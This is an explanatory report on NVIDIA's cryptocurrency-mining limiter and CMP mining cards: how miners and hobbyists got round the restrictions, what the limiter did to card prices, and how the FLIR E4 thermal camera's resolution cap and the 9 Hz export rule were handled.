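These prices look high next to that of the RTX 3060, which NVIDIA had just slowed down. At half its maximum speed, about 22 MH/s, the RTX 3060 cost $15 per MH/s at its list price of $329. A miner who could get one at that price would have paid less for the same speed than with any of these CMP cards, and could have sold it to a gamer afterwards. But few buyers could get one at list price, and a CMP card's lower power use saved money over months of mining. The limiter alone did not make CMP cards the better purchase, and miners bought them largely because they could not get enough other cards.

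Sales of NVIDIA's mining GPUs rose and fell with the mining boom. NVIDIA had planned to sell $50 million worth in the first quarter of fiscal 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia cryptocurrency mining GPU sales soar towards $555 million in six months*, and sold $155 million. On its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, it forecast $400 million for the second quarter, but it sold only $266 million. NVIDIA attributed the shortfall to reduced mining profits on its August call. Sales fell to $105 million in the third quarter and $24 million in the fourth, for a total of $550 million over the fiscal year, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

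Even in the best quarter, CMP revenue was less than a tenth of gaming revenue. Xing estimated from the annual total that NVIDIA sold roughly 460,000 to 640,000 of the cards. The estimate relies on guesses about how sales were split between models and on shop prices, which are higher than what NVIDIA received. Xing considered the estimate too low.

NVIDIA said on its May earnings call that CMP chips did not meet the specifications for a gaming card, so selling them took nothing away from gamers. This is true of the 170HX in a narrow sense, because NVIDIA did not use that chip in any GeForce card. NVIDIA did use it in the A100, so the 170HX had to be a poor substitute for an A100 as well as for a gaming card, and NVIDIA put much more effort into limiting it.

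### How NVIDIA held back the CMP 170HX

The limiter on gaming cards had to detect whether a program was mining. On the 170HX, NVIDIA could instead slow down individual functions that mining does not need, in every program. niconiconi's tests show that NVIDIA chose these functions carefully.

| Function | On the CMP 170HX | Needed for Ethash? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,493 GB/s in theory, close to the A100 | Yes, above all |
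| 32-bit integer arithmetic | 12.5 trillion operations a second, 62.5% of an A100 | Yes |
| Memory size | 8 GB, against 40 or 80 GB on an A100 | Only enough for the dataset |
| 32-bit fused multiply-add | 0.39 trillion operations a second | No |
| Connection to the host computer | 0.85 GB/s | Barely |
| Direct link to other cards | None | No |

The throttled instruction, fused multiply-add, performs most of the arithmetic in scientific and AI programs. Ethash works on integers and doesn't use it. NVIDIA restricted separate additions and multiplications much less, which is why Xing's compiler setting recovered so much speed. niconiconi thought NVIDIA throttled only this instruction because that made the card useless with nearly all existing software and could not affect mining.

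Replacing fused multiply-add with separate multiply and add operations was inconvenient for scientific programs. They rely on libraries that specialists have tuned by hand around the fused operation, so changing a program's own code often isn't enough. The replacement can also change the result, because separate operations round twice while a fused operation rounds once. A program that depends on the extra precision may give wrong answers.

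NVIDIA restricted the card's connection to the host computer in two ways. The chip or its firmware limited the connection to the oldest and slowest generation of PCIe, though niconiconi could not tell whether a fuse, a hardware setting or firmware was responsible. NVIDIA also left small capacitors off the circuit board for 12 of the 16 data lanes, which cut the connection to a quarter of its width. An owner could solder on the capacitors, but this would not remove the first restriction. Editing the firmware was also unlikely to work, according to niconiconi, because NVIDIA had signed it.

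Apart from the missing parts, the 170HX's board was almost identical to an A100's. niconiconi repaired a broken 170HX using leaked A100 circuit diagrams, which matched its board.

### What later buyers got

Ethereum stopped using proof-of-work in September 2022, which ended the one use the CMP cards were good for. By October 2023, second-hand dealers in China were selling the 170HX for $400 to $500, about a tenth of its price two years earlier. Miners could sell old gaming cards to gamers, but the buyers for CMP cards were mostly hobbyists and researchers willing to work around the restrictions.

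In *NVIDIA’s CMP 170HX With An Onboard GA100 GPU*, Wilson cited an early video review showing that the 170HX could not run games. The card was more useful for tasks that needed memory bandwidth more than arithmetic, as physics simulations often do. niconiconi had bought one to develop such simulations. In FluidX3D, a program that simulates fluids by dividing space into small cells, the unmodified code updated 2,276 million cells a second, about the same as on an RTX 3060. After niconiconi changed two lines to avoid fused multiply-add, it updated 7,681 million, 90 percent of an A100's speed. niconiconi still advised people who wanted cheap general-purpose computing to buy a retired AMD mining card instead, which cost about $100 and had no such throttle.

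Xing tested the 170HX on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, chosen so that every layer would fit in 8 GB. A language model first processes the user's text, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one piece at a time, which depends mainly on memory. After the compiler change, the card processed text at 14 to 45 percent of the speed Xing had expected from its hardware. When writing answers, the more heavily compressed versions of the model ran at 50 to 78 percent of the expected speed. The card used about as much energy as an A100 would for the same output.

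The restrictions held for about five years, until the price of AI hardware made removing them worthwhile. In 2026 hobbyists released software that restored most of the disabled memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, the 8 GB cards could then use up to 64 GB, and their price on eBay rose from around $250 to over $1,000. A user who rented eight unlocked cards in July 2026 posted measurements in the NVIDIA forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. 32-bit arithmetic ran at 12.6 trillion operations a second, its full theoretical speed, and 64-bit arithmetic had also recovered, but 8-bit integer arithmetic was still far slower than on an A100.

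In November 2026 the hardware researcher Kate Land went further with a permanent modification that overrode settings NVIDIA had fixed in the chip's fuses at the factory. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that nine of the ten 8 GB cards Land examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. In a test of 16-bit arithmetic, one modified card performed 85.9 trillion operations a second, compared with 72.5 trillion for a retail A100.

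Tom's Hardware had described the 170HX as a way to use chips that failed the A100's quality checks, and some of its chips surely had failed them. Land's sample is small, but it suggests that NVIDIA had disabled a lot of working memory. Buyers cannot tell in advance whether a card's disabled memory works. Other owners who tried the modification reported both successes and failures, and one hobbyist took nearly 15 hours to complete it.

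## How the mining limiter was defeated, and what it achieved

NVIDIA was the first to lift its own mining limiter, and did so by accident. Miners recovered part of the lost speed after about three months but needed almost a year to recover the rest, so the common account that they bypassed the limiter within months is only partly true.

The table counts time from the release of the RTX 3060 (25 February 2021), the announcement of the wider version 2 limiter (18 May 2021), or the release of the version 3 cards (January 2022).

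| Date | Bypass | Ethereum mining speed, as a share of the full rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2021 | NVIDIA driver 470.05, on the first RTX 3060 | 100% | 18 days |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner 39.0, on version 2 cards | About 70% | 3 months |
| 7 October 2021 | T-Rex 0.24.0, mining two coins at once | About 30%, with the rest of the card on another coin | Under 5 months |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash QuickMiner, on version 2 cards | 100% | Just under 12 months |
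| 17 May 2022 | NBMiner 41.5 and GMiner, on version 3 cards | About 90% | About 4 months |

### NVIDIA's own driver

On 15 March 2021, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* reported that driver 470.05 disabled the limiter. NVIDIA had distributed the driver to developers through Microsoft's Windows Insider Program, and owners only had to install it. NVIDIA soon admitted the mistake, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Notebookcheck reported that the card's mining speed rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. The card's memory allows 44 MH/s at normal speed, so the miners who reached 50 must have overclocked the memory.

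Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described the limiter as essentially a software security system, which would succeed only if nobody defeated it. Here the weak point was NVIDIA's control over its own releases. The company could not take the driver back, and Notebookcheck found it still freely available after the admission. More than a year later, in May 2022, Kryptex's *Changelog* (2022) was still telling owners of the original RTX 3060 to stay on 470.05. (Kryptex makes an app that runs other developers' mining programs.)

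The driver seems to have suited a gamer with one card better than a mining farm. Lolliedieb's *lolMiner 1.29*, a mining program for Linux, was presented as an alternative to the "popular Windows solution". According to its release notes, it differed partly in that it worked with several cards in one computer and with risers, the extension cables that let miners mount cards away from the motherboard. It reached only about three quarters of full speed, and only with a few old Linux drivers, the newest from January 2021.

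The revised cards of May 2021 had firmware that blocked old drivers, which ended both methods for new buyers. At least one owner of a revised RTX 3060 found that driver 470.05 did not recognise the new chip and would not install.

### Staying below the threshold

The next bypass did not depend on a mistake by NVIDIA. On 15 August 2021, the developer NebuTech released version 39.0 of the mining program NBMiner, according to the changelog in the forum thread *NBMiner update unlocks up to 70% of NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR series*. This version recovered about 70 percent of full speed on limited cards.

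NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.0* shows roughly how miners got around the limiter. The user sets a target, such as 68 percent of an unlimited card's speed, and the program tries to mine at that rate. A higher target gives more speed but also makes the card more likely to enter a "lock state" and become much slower. The limiter therefore allowed some Ethereum mining and cut the speed sharply only when its detector was triggered. A program that stayed just below the level that triggered the detector could run indefinitely.

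Miners then looked for the exact level that triggered the limiter. NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.6* raised the default targets to 71 and 74 percent and added automatic tuning, which lowered the target by half a percentage point if the card locked twice within 15 minutes. Each test cost the miner a few minutes of income, and NVIDIA could not stop the testing.

NVIDIA could change the detector through new drivers, and NBMiner 39.0 did not work with Windows driver 471.11. But miners could stay on a driver that worked for them, and a stricter detector would presumably have been more likely to slow programs that were not mining.

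This bypass brought mining speed to about 70 percent of an unlimited card's, but it recovered only a little over a third of the speed the limiter had taken away. RedShark News' *Crypto miners bypass Nvidia Lite Hash Rate limiters* gives about 60 MH/s for an unlimited RTX 3060 Ti, 30 for a limited one and 41 for a limited one running the new program, so the program regained 11 of the 30 MH/s lost.

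### A second coin in the spare capacity

T-Rex, a rival mining program, took advantage of the limiter's narrow target by mining two coins at once. 2Miners describes version 0.24.0, which it dates to 7 October 2021, as the first version to get round the limiter this way. According to trexminer's *T-Rex 0.24.0*, the card mined Ethereum at about 30 percent of full speed and used the remaining 70 percent or so to mine Ergo, Ravencoin or Conflux.

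Ethereum mining at that rate did not trigger the detector, and neither did mining the other coin. An RTX 3080 Ti could mine Ethereum at 35.4 MH/s and Ergo at 183.3 MH/s at the same time, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia GPU mining limiter 100% dodged by mining two cryptocurrencies at once*. These rates cannot be added together because one attempt at Ergo takes much less work than one at Ethereum.

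This method had two drawbacks. The card had to hold both coins' datasets in memory, so it needed at least 8 GB, or 10 GB for some pairs. Most of the card's work also went into a smaller coin, where each new miner noticeably reduced the others' income.

### The theft of February 2022

In late February 2022, a group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have broken into NVIDIA's network and copied more than a terabyte of data. The group said it had source code for drivers and firmware, as well as employees' credentials (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations*, 2022).

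The group that stole NVIDIA's data asked for a software update instead of money, the usual demand in such thefts. In a message quoted by Sophos, it told NVIDIA to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that removed the limiter, or it would publish a folder of hardware designs. By 28 February it had released a first batch of files. Vumetric's *Hackers to NVIDIA* (2022) quotes the group describing them as secret driver material, including "Falcon, LHR, and such". Falcon is the small processor in NVIDIA's chips that runs signed firmware.

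The group also offered a finished bypass for sale. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* (2022) reported that it covered version 2 of the limiter on the chips used in most of the faster cards. This is hard to reconcile with the group's demand that NVIDIA remove the limiter, since a group with a working bypass would not have needed NVIDIA to do so. Perhaps the group did not have a working bypass, or had one too awkward for ordinary owners to use. Only NVIDIA can sign new firmware for its cards, which would explain why the group wanted the company to issue the update.

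NVIDIA kept the limiter. By May, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* reported that police appeared to have arrested the group's members, apparently teenagers, and that the group probably never got to publish a bypass.

Some miners found other ways to get full speed. In March 2022, sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Goofish offered desktop cards built around NVIDIA's laptop chips, which had no limiter, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*. Other miners downloaded supposed unlocking programs that turned out to be malware.

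### Full speed

On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, a large supplier of mining software, said in a tweet reproduced by The Cryptonomist that it was the first to unlock limited cards completely. The feature was in a test version of its program QuickMiner, which ran only on Windows and worked only for Ethereum's algorithm. It did not work on the two version 3 cards, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the program on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card's mining speed rose from 77 MH/s to a steady 108 to 110, with its memory at 108 degrees Celsius. The Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 MH/s, up from between 85 and 88, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The RTX 3080 Ti's memory delivers 912 billion bytes a second at normal speed, enough for about 111 MH/s,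 so the limiter was no longer slowing the card.

NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably to make it harder for NVIDIA to respond, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested. Its rivals caught up within days. Kryptex added full unlocks to its app from NBMiner on 8 May, T-Rex on 11 May and GMiner on 12 May. A day is very little time to take apart and copy a competitor's program, so NBMiner's developer, NebuTech, was probably already close to a solution or had access to the same information.

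According to NebuTech's *Releases*, users had to run NBMiner with administrator rights to use its full unlock, which NebuTech had verified on only one Windows driver (512.15) and one Linux driver (510.60). The full unlock therefore probably interfered with the driver itself, or with the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, whereas the partial unlock had needed only to control how fast the card mined. NiceHash's full unlock may have worked differently.

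NVIDIA's drivers from 512.95 on Windows and 515 on Linux blocked the unlock, so NebuTech told miners not to install them. A computer that only mines can run the same driver for years because it doesn't need the updates that gamers install for new games. NVIDIA could have raised the minimum driver version only by changing the firmware on cards people already owned, and miners had no reason to install such an update.

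Developers partly bypassed version 3 ten days later. On 17 May Kryptex added versions of GMiner and NBMiner that reached 90 percent of full mining speed on the two remaining cards. NiceHash followed on 19 May, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* estimated that the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had run at about 65 MH/s in the site's test, could now reach roughly 104 MH/s. None of the developers said why they could not unlock the last 10 percent.

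The same version of NBMiner added an unlock for Ergo, so the limiter evidently slowed that coin too under some conditions.

### What the full unlock was worth

Press reports put the RTX 3080 Ti's speed before the full unlock at 77, about 80, or 85 to 88 MH/s. Half of the card's full 117 MH/s is about 58, so those cards were already using the partial unlock. In May 2022 NiceHash was offering miners an increase from about 70 percent to 100 percent of full speed, or roughly 37 MH/s on this card.

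Tom's Hardware put the card's mining profit at about $3.50 a day that month, or 3 cents a day for each MH/s at 117 MH/s. Assuming profit rose in proportion to speed, the table uses that rate to value the difference between 80 and 117 MH/s until Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022.

| | One RTX 3080 Ti | 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit per day | $1.10 | $1,100 |
| Extra profit per 30 days | $33 | $33,000 |
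| Extra profit over the 131 days that were left | $145 | $145,000 |
| A mining program's 1 percent fee over the same 131 days | $4.60 | $4,600 |

*Lhr unlock miners*, a forum thread, lists the fee as 1 percent for T-Rex, GMiner and NBMiner and about 0.7 percent for lolMiner. A miner therefore paid about 3.5 cents a day for a gain of $1.10.

Nobody published what a bypass cost to develop. If three engineers had worked on one for six months, each on $150,000 a year, it would have cost $225,000. A farm that developed a bypass only for itself would have needed about 1,550 such cards to recover the money before September. A software company charging 1 percent would have needed about 49,000, which is a lot for one farm but not for a popular program. Analysts at Jon Peddie Research (JPR) estimated that miners bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021 alone.

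Competition gave developers another reason to work on defeating the limiter. Miners can change programs in minutes, and the fee applies to all their income, so a developer whose program unlocked 70 percent of a card's mining speed stood to lose nearly all its users to one that unlocked 100 percent. This also helps explain why four programs offered a full unlock within days.

The full unlock would have been worth much more in 2021. That August, Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3090 earned $8 to $9 a day after costs, or about 7 cents for each MH/s. At that rate, the last 37 MH/s of an RTX 3080 Ti were worth about $2.60 a day. Developers had a stronger incentive then than the following May, but they did not find a full unlock until ten weeks after someone stole the limiter's source code. The timing suggests that the stolen files helped, but months of probing the limiter might have succeeded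 by then anyway.

By May, the unlock did not make a card worth buying for mining. Tom's Hardware's *AMD RX 6000-Series GPUs Are Much Cheaper Than Nvidia RTX 30-Series Cards* listed a new RTX 3080 Ti at $1,199.99 on 18 May. At $3.50 a day, the card would have taken 343 days to pay for itself. In the 131 days that remained, it could earn about $460 if mining income held steady. The buyer would then have had to resell it for at least $740 to break even, while miners were leaving the market.

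### Did gamers get more cards?

NVIDIA could not check whether the limiter had brought gamers more cards. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners, according to ForkLog.

If miners bought about 700,000 of the 2.8 million graphics cards sold in the first quarter of 2021, as JPR estimated, a limiter that drove them all away would have given other buyers at most a third more cards. That would have helped, though miners were not the only cause of the shortage.

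Price trackers give better evidence of the limiter's effect on demand. The June 2021 figures in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a running survey of completed sales, cover the weeks when limited versions of existing cards first reached shops. Prices of the three newly limited models fell by 8.5 to 12.6 percent in about a month. The price of the RTX 3090, which had no limiter, fell by 4.4 percent, and prices of AMD's four unlimited cards fell by an average of 4.6 percent.

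That looks like an effect of the limiter, but it depends on the dates chosen. TechPowerUp reported eBay prices that the Reddit user gregable had collected from 16 May into the summer. The price of the unlimited RTX 3090 fell by 32 percent over that period, while prices of the RTX 3080 and 3070 fell by 25 percent. Mining had become less profitable, which lowered the price of the card that mined fastest.

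Comparisons between similar cards give clearer results. The RTX 3070 Ti is faster in games than the RTX 3070 and had a list price 20 percent higher, but every 3070 Ti had the limiter and many 3070s did not. In July 2021, Tom's Hardware found that the 3070 Ti sold for only 3 percent more, and by early August it was slightly cheaper than the 3070. If street prices had matched the ratio of list prices, the 3070 Ti would have sold for about $1,275 in July, but it sold for $1,096, about 14 percent less.

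The RTX 3090 was barely faster in games than the mining-limited RTX 3080 Ti, but it mined almost twice as fast and sold for about $600 more, twice the difference in their list prices. Some buyers may also have wanted its 24 GB of memory.

These comparisons suggest that the limiter made cards less attractive to miners and somewhat cheaper for gamers, although the limited 3080 Ti still sold for 57 percent above its list price in July.

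A simple model helps show why halving the speed was not enough. Linus Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, a finance study, assumed that miners bid for a card until it earned them no profit. The price is then

C = a · H · E · T

where H is the card's hash rate, E the price of ether, T the time the miner expects to mine, and a the amount of ether earned for each unit of hash rate. Halving H halves the most a miner will pay.

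Between June and September 2021, an RTX 3080 sold for an average of $1,661 on the resale site StockX. Wilson's calculation used the card's unlimited hash rate. If miners had set the resale price, a card mining at half speed would still have been worth about $830 to them, against a list price of $699. At 70 percent speed, after the partial unlock, it would have been worth about $1,160. An RTX 3060 Ti at half speed would have been worth $513, against a list price of $399. These values are somewhat too high because they leave out electricity costs. Even so, a miner who found a limited card at list price that summer would often have had reason to buy it.

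Wilson's test also suggests that miners were not the only buyers affecting resale prices. According to the formula, a 1 percent rise in ether's price should raise a card's price by 1 percent. Wilson found a same-day rise of only 0.22 percent for the RTX 3080 and 0.19 percent for the 3060 Ti. The RTX 3070 and 3090 showed no significant link, and the link for the 3060 Ti disappeared when Wilson extended the data to December. Resale prices may take longer than a day to react. But if gamers would have paid most of those prices anyway, even a perfect limiter could not have brought them down to list price.

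AMD's cards are a rough comparison group because AMD put no limiter on them. The German site 3DCenter tracked prices at shops in Germany and Austria. At the peak in May 2021, NVIDIA's RTX 30 cards cost 218 percent more than their list prices and AMD's RX 6000 cards cost 116 percent more, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce And AMD Radeon Graphics Card Prices Drop Again Approaching MSRP*.

By August NVIDIA's markup had fallen to 48 percent. AMD's must have been at least 45 percent, since HWCooling's *GPUs finally getting cheaper, Radeon prices are lowest in a year* called AMD's February 2022 markup of 45 percent its lowest in over a year. So NVIDIA's prices more than halved in the months when limited cards arrived, while AMD's fell by at most a third.

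The limiter may have caused some of that difference, but ether also fell to under $1,750 by late July 2021, and China cracked down on large-scale mining. NVIDIA's fastest cards mined much faster than AMD's, so mining had added more to their prices, which had further to fall with or without a limiter.

Miners could also buy older NVIDIA cards without the limiter, or AMD cards. In August 2021, according to Tom's Hardware, the two-year-old AMD Radeon RX 5700 XT was selling on eBay for an average of $829, about double its launch price. It mined at about 55 MH/s on relatively little power. It far outsold AMD's newer cards, and Tom's Hardware thought miners were the reason. Gamers on a budget were also looking for used cards like this, so some miners deterred from new cards by the limiter took cards those gamers might otherwise have bought.

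In early 2022, NiceHash said in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash earns its money from miners, and price differences from the previous summer suggest that it was exaggerating, though its claim was closer to the truth by then. In a forum post from around that time, legcramp compared the prices of limited and unlimited versions of the same models and found a difference of about $100 on the RTX 3060 Ti and none on the RTX 3080.

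Prices of limited cards kept falling after the full unlock in May 2022, although removing the limiter should have raised them if it had still been holding miners back. In the three weeks up to 8 May, 3DCenter put NVIDIA's cards 14 percent above list price and AMD's 7 percent above, according to Digital Trends' *GPU prices drop again, but there's still a long way to go*. Some weeks later, NVIDIA's were 2 percent above and AMD's 8 percent below, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD GPU Prices Fall Below MSRP in Europe*.

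Mining income was pulling down the prices of cards with and without a limiter. Between 5 December 2021 and 17 April 2022, the resale price of an RTX 3080 fell 44 percent, from $1,942 to $1,082, according to The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*. The price of an AMD RX 480, an old card without a limiter, fell 40 percent, from $240 to $144.

Ethereum mining ended 485 days after version 2 of the limiter was announced. For the first 89 days, the limiter halved a card's Ethereum mining speed. For the next 265, a miner with the right program lost about 30 percent, and for the last 131 nothing. Over the whole period, the limiter cut a version 2 card's potential Ethereum output by about a quarter. It cut potential income by a larger share because mining paid best in the earlier months, though miners who also mined a second coin recovered some of the loss.

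### The end of Ethereum mining

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake, in which the network chooses who adds the next block from among people who have put up ether as a deposit. The change, known as the Merge, immediately ended Ethereum mining.

Many miners moved their cards to other coins after Ethereum's switch away from mining. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, found that the hash rates of coins mined on graphics cards, such as Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, jumped just after the switch. The hash rate of Bitcoin, which is mined on custom chips, barely changed. They estimate that this migration cancelled about 30 percent of the electricity saving.

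That percentage is probably rough. Their lowest estimate of the saving in the United States alone is 6.8 million kilowatt-hours every hour, but Ethereum used only about 2.6 million worldwide before the switch, if the estimate of 23 million megawatt-hours a year in *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) is right.

The other coins could not replace the lost income. D'Aria, who tracks resale prices, had warned in The Block that Ethereum made up 97 percent of all income from mining on graphics cards. If every card had moved to the other coins, a card that made $3.50 a day would have made about 10 cents, less than its electricity cost.

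Within a month, NVIDIA dropped the limiter from its Windows driver 522.25 and Linux driver 520.56.06, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. NVIDIA did not mention the change in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that a Reddit user had noticed an RTX 3080 Ti mining at 112 MH/s, double its usual speed. TechPowerUp thought NVIDIA was trying to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* said NVIDIA removed the limiter because it no longer had a purpose. PC Gamer also tested the new driver by mining Ethereum Classic.

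Lapsus$ had demanded new firmware for every card in the series, but in the end NVIDIA needed only a new driver.

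## Thermal cameras: an export cap and a sales cap in one product

A thermal camera makes a picture from the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Cheap models often have two performance caps. Because of export rules, makers limit the frame rate to 9 pictures per second or fewer. Some makers also reduce the resolution of their cheaper models, so that customers who want a sharper picture have to buy a more expensive one. In 2013 hobbyists removed the resolution cap from a new camera within weeks, but the frame rate stayed capped.

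### The 9-frame rule

An ordinary thermal camera forms its picture on a grid of tiny heat-sensing elements called microbolometers, each of which supplies one pixel. Entry 6A003.b.4.b of the Commerce Control List covers these cameras but excludes those with "a maximum frame rate equal to or less than 9 Hz" (frames per second), according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, as of August 2026. The slower cameras fall under entry 6A993.a, which has only anti-terrorism controls.

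| Camera | Entry | Countries for which an ordinary civilian sale needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Hz or less, any resolution | 6A993.a | Few, mainly those under anti-terrorism controls |
| Above 9 and up to 60 Hz, with no more than 111,000 elements | 6A003.b.4.b | Most countries outside a group of allies |
| Above 60 Hz, or more than 111,000 elements | 6A003.b.4.b | All except Canada, with some exemptions |

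The threshold of 111,000 elements is just above the 110,592 elements of a 384 by 288 sensor. At frame rates below 9 Hz, the number of elements makes no difference, so a maker can export a high-resolution camera as easily as a low-resolution one.

Many manufacturers therefore sell the same model in "fast video" and "slow video" versions, according to a US Department of Energy guide. The sensor itself isn't necessarily slow. Hobbyists found that one thermal module sent 27 images a second but sent each one three times, so only nine were new.

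The exception for 9 Hz cameras does not require the cap to be hard to remove. A faster camera can also be exempt if it is built into a car to help the driver, but it must contain "an active mechanism that forces the camera not to function" when someone takes it out. For 9 Hz cameras, entry 6D003.c instead controls software designed or modified to remove the frame-rate restriction and take the camera past 9 Hz. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this control in May 2009 and explained in the Federal Register (2009) that it wanted to cover software for cameras that had already left the country.

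Exporters also need a licence to send slow cameras to foreign armies. MegaDepot's *Certification for 9Hz Thermal Imaging Products*, a form for buyers of cameras from the American maker FLIR, forbids transfers to armed forces, national police and intelligence organisations outside the United States and Canada.

### What a slow picture is good for

BIS said in 2009 that a camera with a higher frame rate generally captures more detail about a moving object's path and shows its motion more smoothly. The table gives how far various things travel between frames.

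| Subject | Speed | Between frames at 9 Hz | Between frames at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a house | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person walking | 1.4 m/s | 16 cm | 2 cm |
| Car at 100 km/h | 28 m/s | 3.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Geran-2 drone | 50 m/s | 5.6 m | 0.8 m |

Someone aiming at the car through a 9 Hz camera may see a picture a ninth of a second old, and the car may have moved most of its length since then. Software that tracks a target between frames also has to search a wider area for it. A camera on a moving vehicle has the same problem with a stationary scene, because the whole picture shifts from one frame to the next.

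The 9 Hz cap matters very little to a building inspector. Vision Systems Design, a trade magazine, listed the uses of FLIR's 9 Hz hand-held cameras as finding overheated equipment, damp, missing insulation and air leaks, none of which move. A parked lorry or a soldier lying still also shows up just as well at 9 Hz as at 60 Hz. The cap makes a camera a poor gunsight for moving targets but leaves it useful for watching and searching, which is presumably why the military end-user rule applies to slow cameras too.

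### The FLIR E4

FLIR's new range in 2013 had four models, all limited to 9 Hz. The E4 produced thermal images of 80 by 60 pixels, the E5 120 by 90, the E6 160 by 120 and the E8 320 by 240. The E8's images had 16 times as many pixels as the E4's. The E8 cost about $6,000 and the E4 $1,000, according to Hackaday (2013), a website about modifying electronics.

On 13 October 2013, mikeselectricstuff (2013) posted *Flir E4 Thermal imaging camera teardown*, a thread on the EEVblog electronics forum about taking an E4 apart. The camera contained the same sensor as the £4,700 E8, with 320 by 240 elements running at 60 frames a second, but software limited its resolution.

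By 4 November, Hackaday had described how to remove the sales cap. The owner put the camera's serial number into a configuration file, packed a few files together and installed them with FLIR's own software. Forum members had disassembled the camera's code to find out what it checked. Some also switched on functions that even the E8 lacked, including digital zoom and a manual temperature mode. In December, *Flir E4* (Stuart, 2013) showed before-and-after pictures on a tool-review site.

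FLIR responded with new firmware. The February 2014 version moved the resolution setting into a memory chip, which tomas123 (2014) called the new "dongle" in the same thread. It also removed the tool that owners could have used to rewrite that chip. FLIR kept changing the protection in later versions until the end of 2016.

| Firmware | FLIR's change | When hobbyists got round it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | None (original version) | By 4 November 2013 |
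| 1.21, February 2014 | Resolution setting moved to a memory chip | First signs of success in March 2014 |
| 2.3, by July 2014 | Configuration file apparently encrypted | October 2014, for resolution only |
| 2.8, by January 2016 | Not known | January 2016, by going back to 2.3 |
| 2.11 | Not known | December 2016, without going back |

The longest of these delays was a little over three months. FLIR also did not reliably stop owners from reinstalling older firmware, which a minimum version number in the chip could have prevented.

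The hack may not have cost FLIR money. Members of the thread voted in a poll on whether it had made them buy an E4. Of the 990 votes, 446 came from people who bought a thermal camera they had not previously considered, and 279 from people who chose the E4 over a competitor at a similar price. Only 49 came from people who had planned to buy an E5, E6 or E8. At $1,000 each, the 725 extra sales would have brought in $725,000. The 49 lost upgrades would have cost FLIR at most $5,000 each, or $245,000.

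These votes came from 808 members, so some chose more than one answer. An electronics forum also has far more hobbyists than a trade show does. FLIR had more to lose among firms that bought E8s for their staff. Each firm that bought a modified E4 instead of an E8 cost FLIR as much revenue as five new hobbyists brought in.

*Adventures with Infrared*, a blog post by an owner who had also modified an E4, compared FLIR with Rigol, an oscilloscope maker whose paid features hobbyists had unlocked. The Rigol options cost a few hundred dollars and were not useful to everyone, whereas anyone with a thermal camera would like a sharper picture. The post also argued that FLIR would look bad selling identical hardware at $1,000 and $6,000, even if that was the most cost-effective way to recover development costs.

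### Why the frame rate stayed at 9

The E4's sensor already ran at 60 frames a second, so the camera discarded more than five-sixths of its pictures. Forum members noticed this and tried to recover the missing pictures. One changed four bytes in the camera's main program, after which its settings reported 30 frames a second, but the real rate stayed below 10. Another thought extracting the full stream would be straightforward and just needed some work. mikeselectricstuff kept a list of successful modifications at the top of the thread until December 2016, and it includes no frame-rate unlock for the E4. Somebody may have managed it privately, but it did not become something an ordinary owner could install.

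The resolution cap was easier to remove than the frame-rate cap. FLIR also sold the E8, which produced a 320 by 240 picture, so the software already existed and the hobbyists only had to make an E4 use it. FLIR sold no camera in this range that ran faster than 9 Hz, so there was probably no finished fast mode to switch on.

There was also less demand for a higher frame rate than for higher resolution. A member who had looked into the frame rate said the camera was already quick enough and had no great urge to continue. That is only one person's view, but the same people kept defeating new resolution locks for three years, and they had the skill to put more work into the frame rate if they had wanted it badly.

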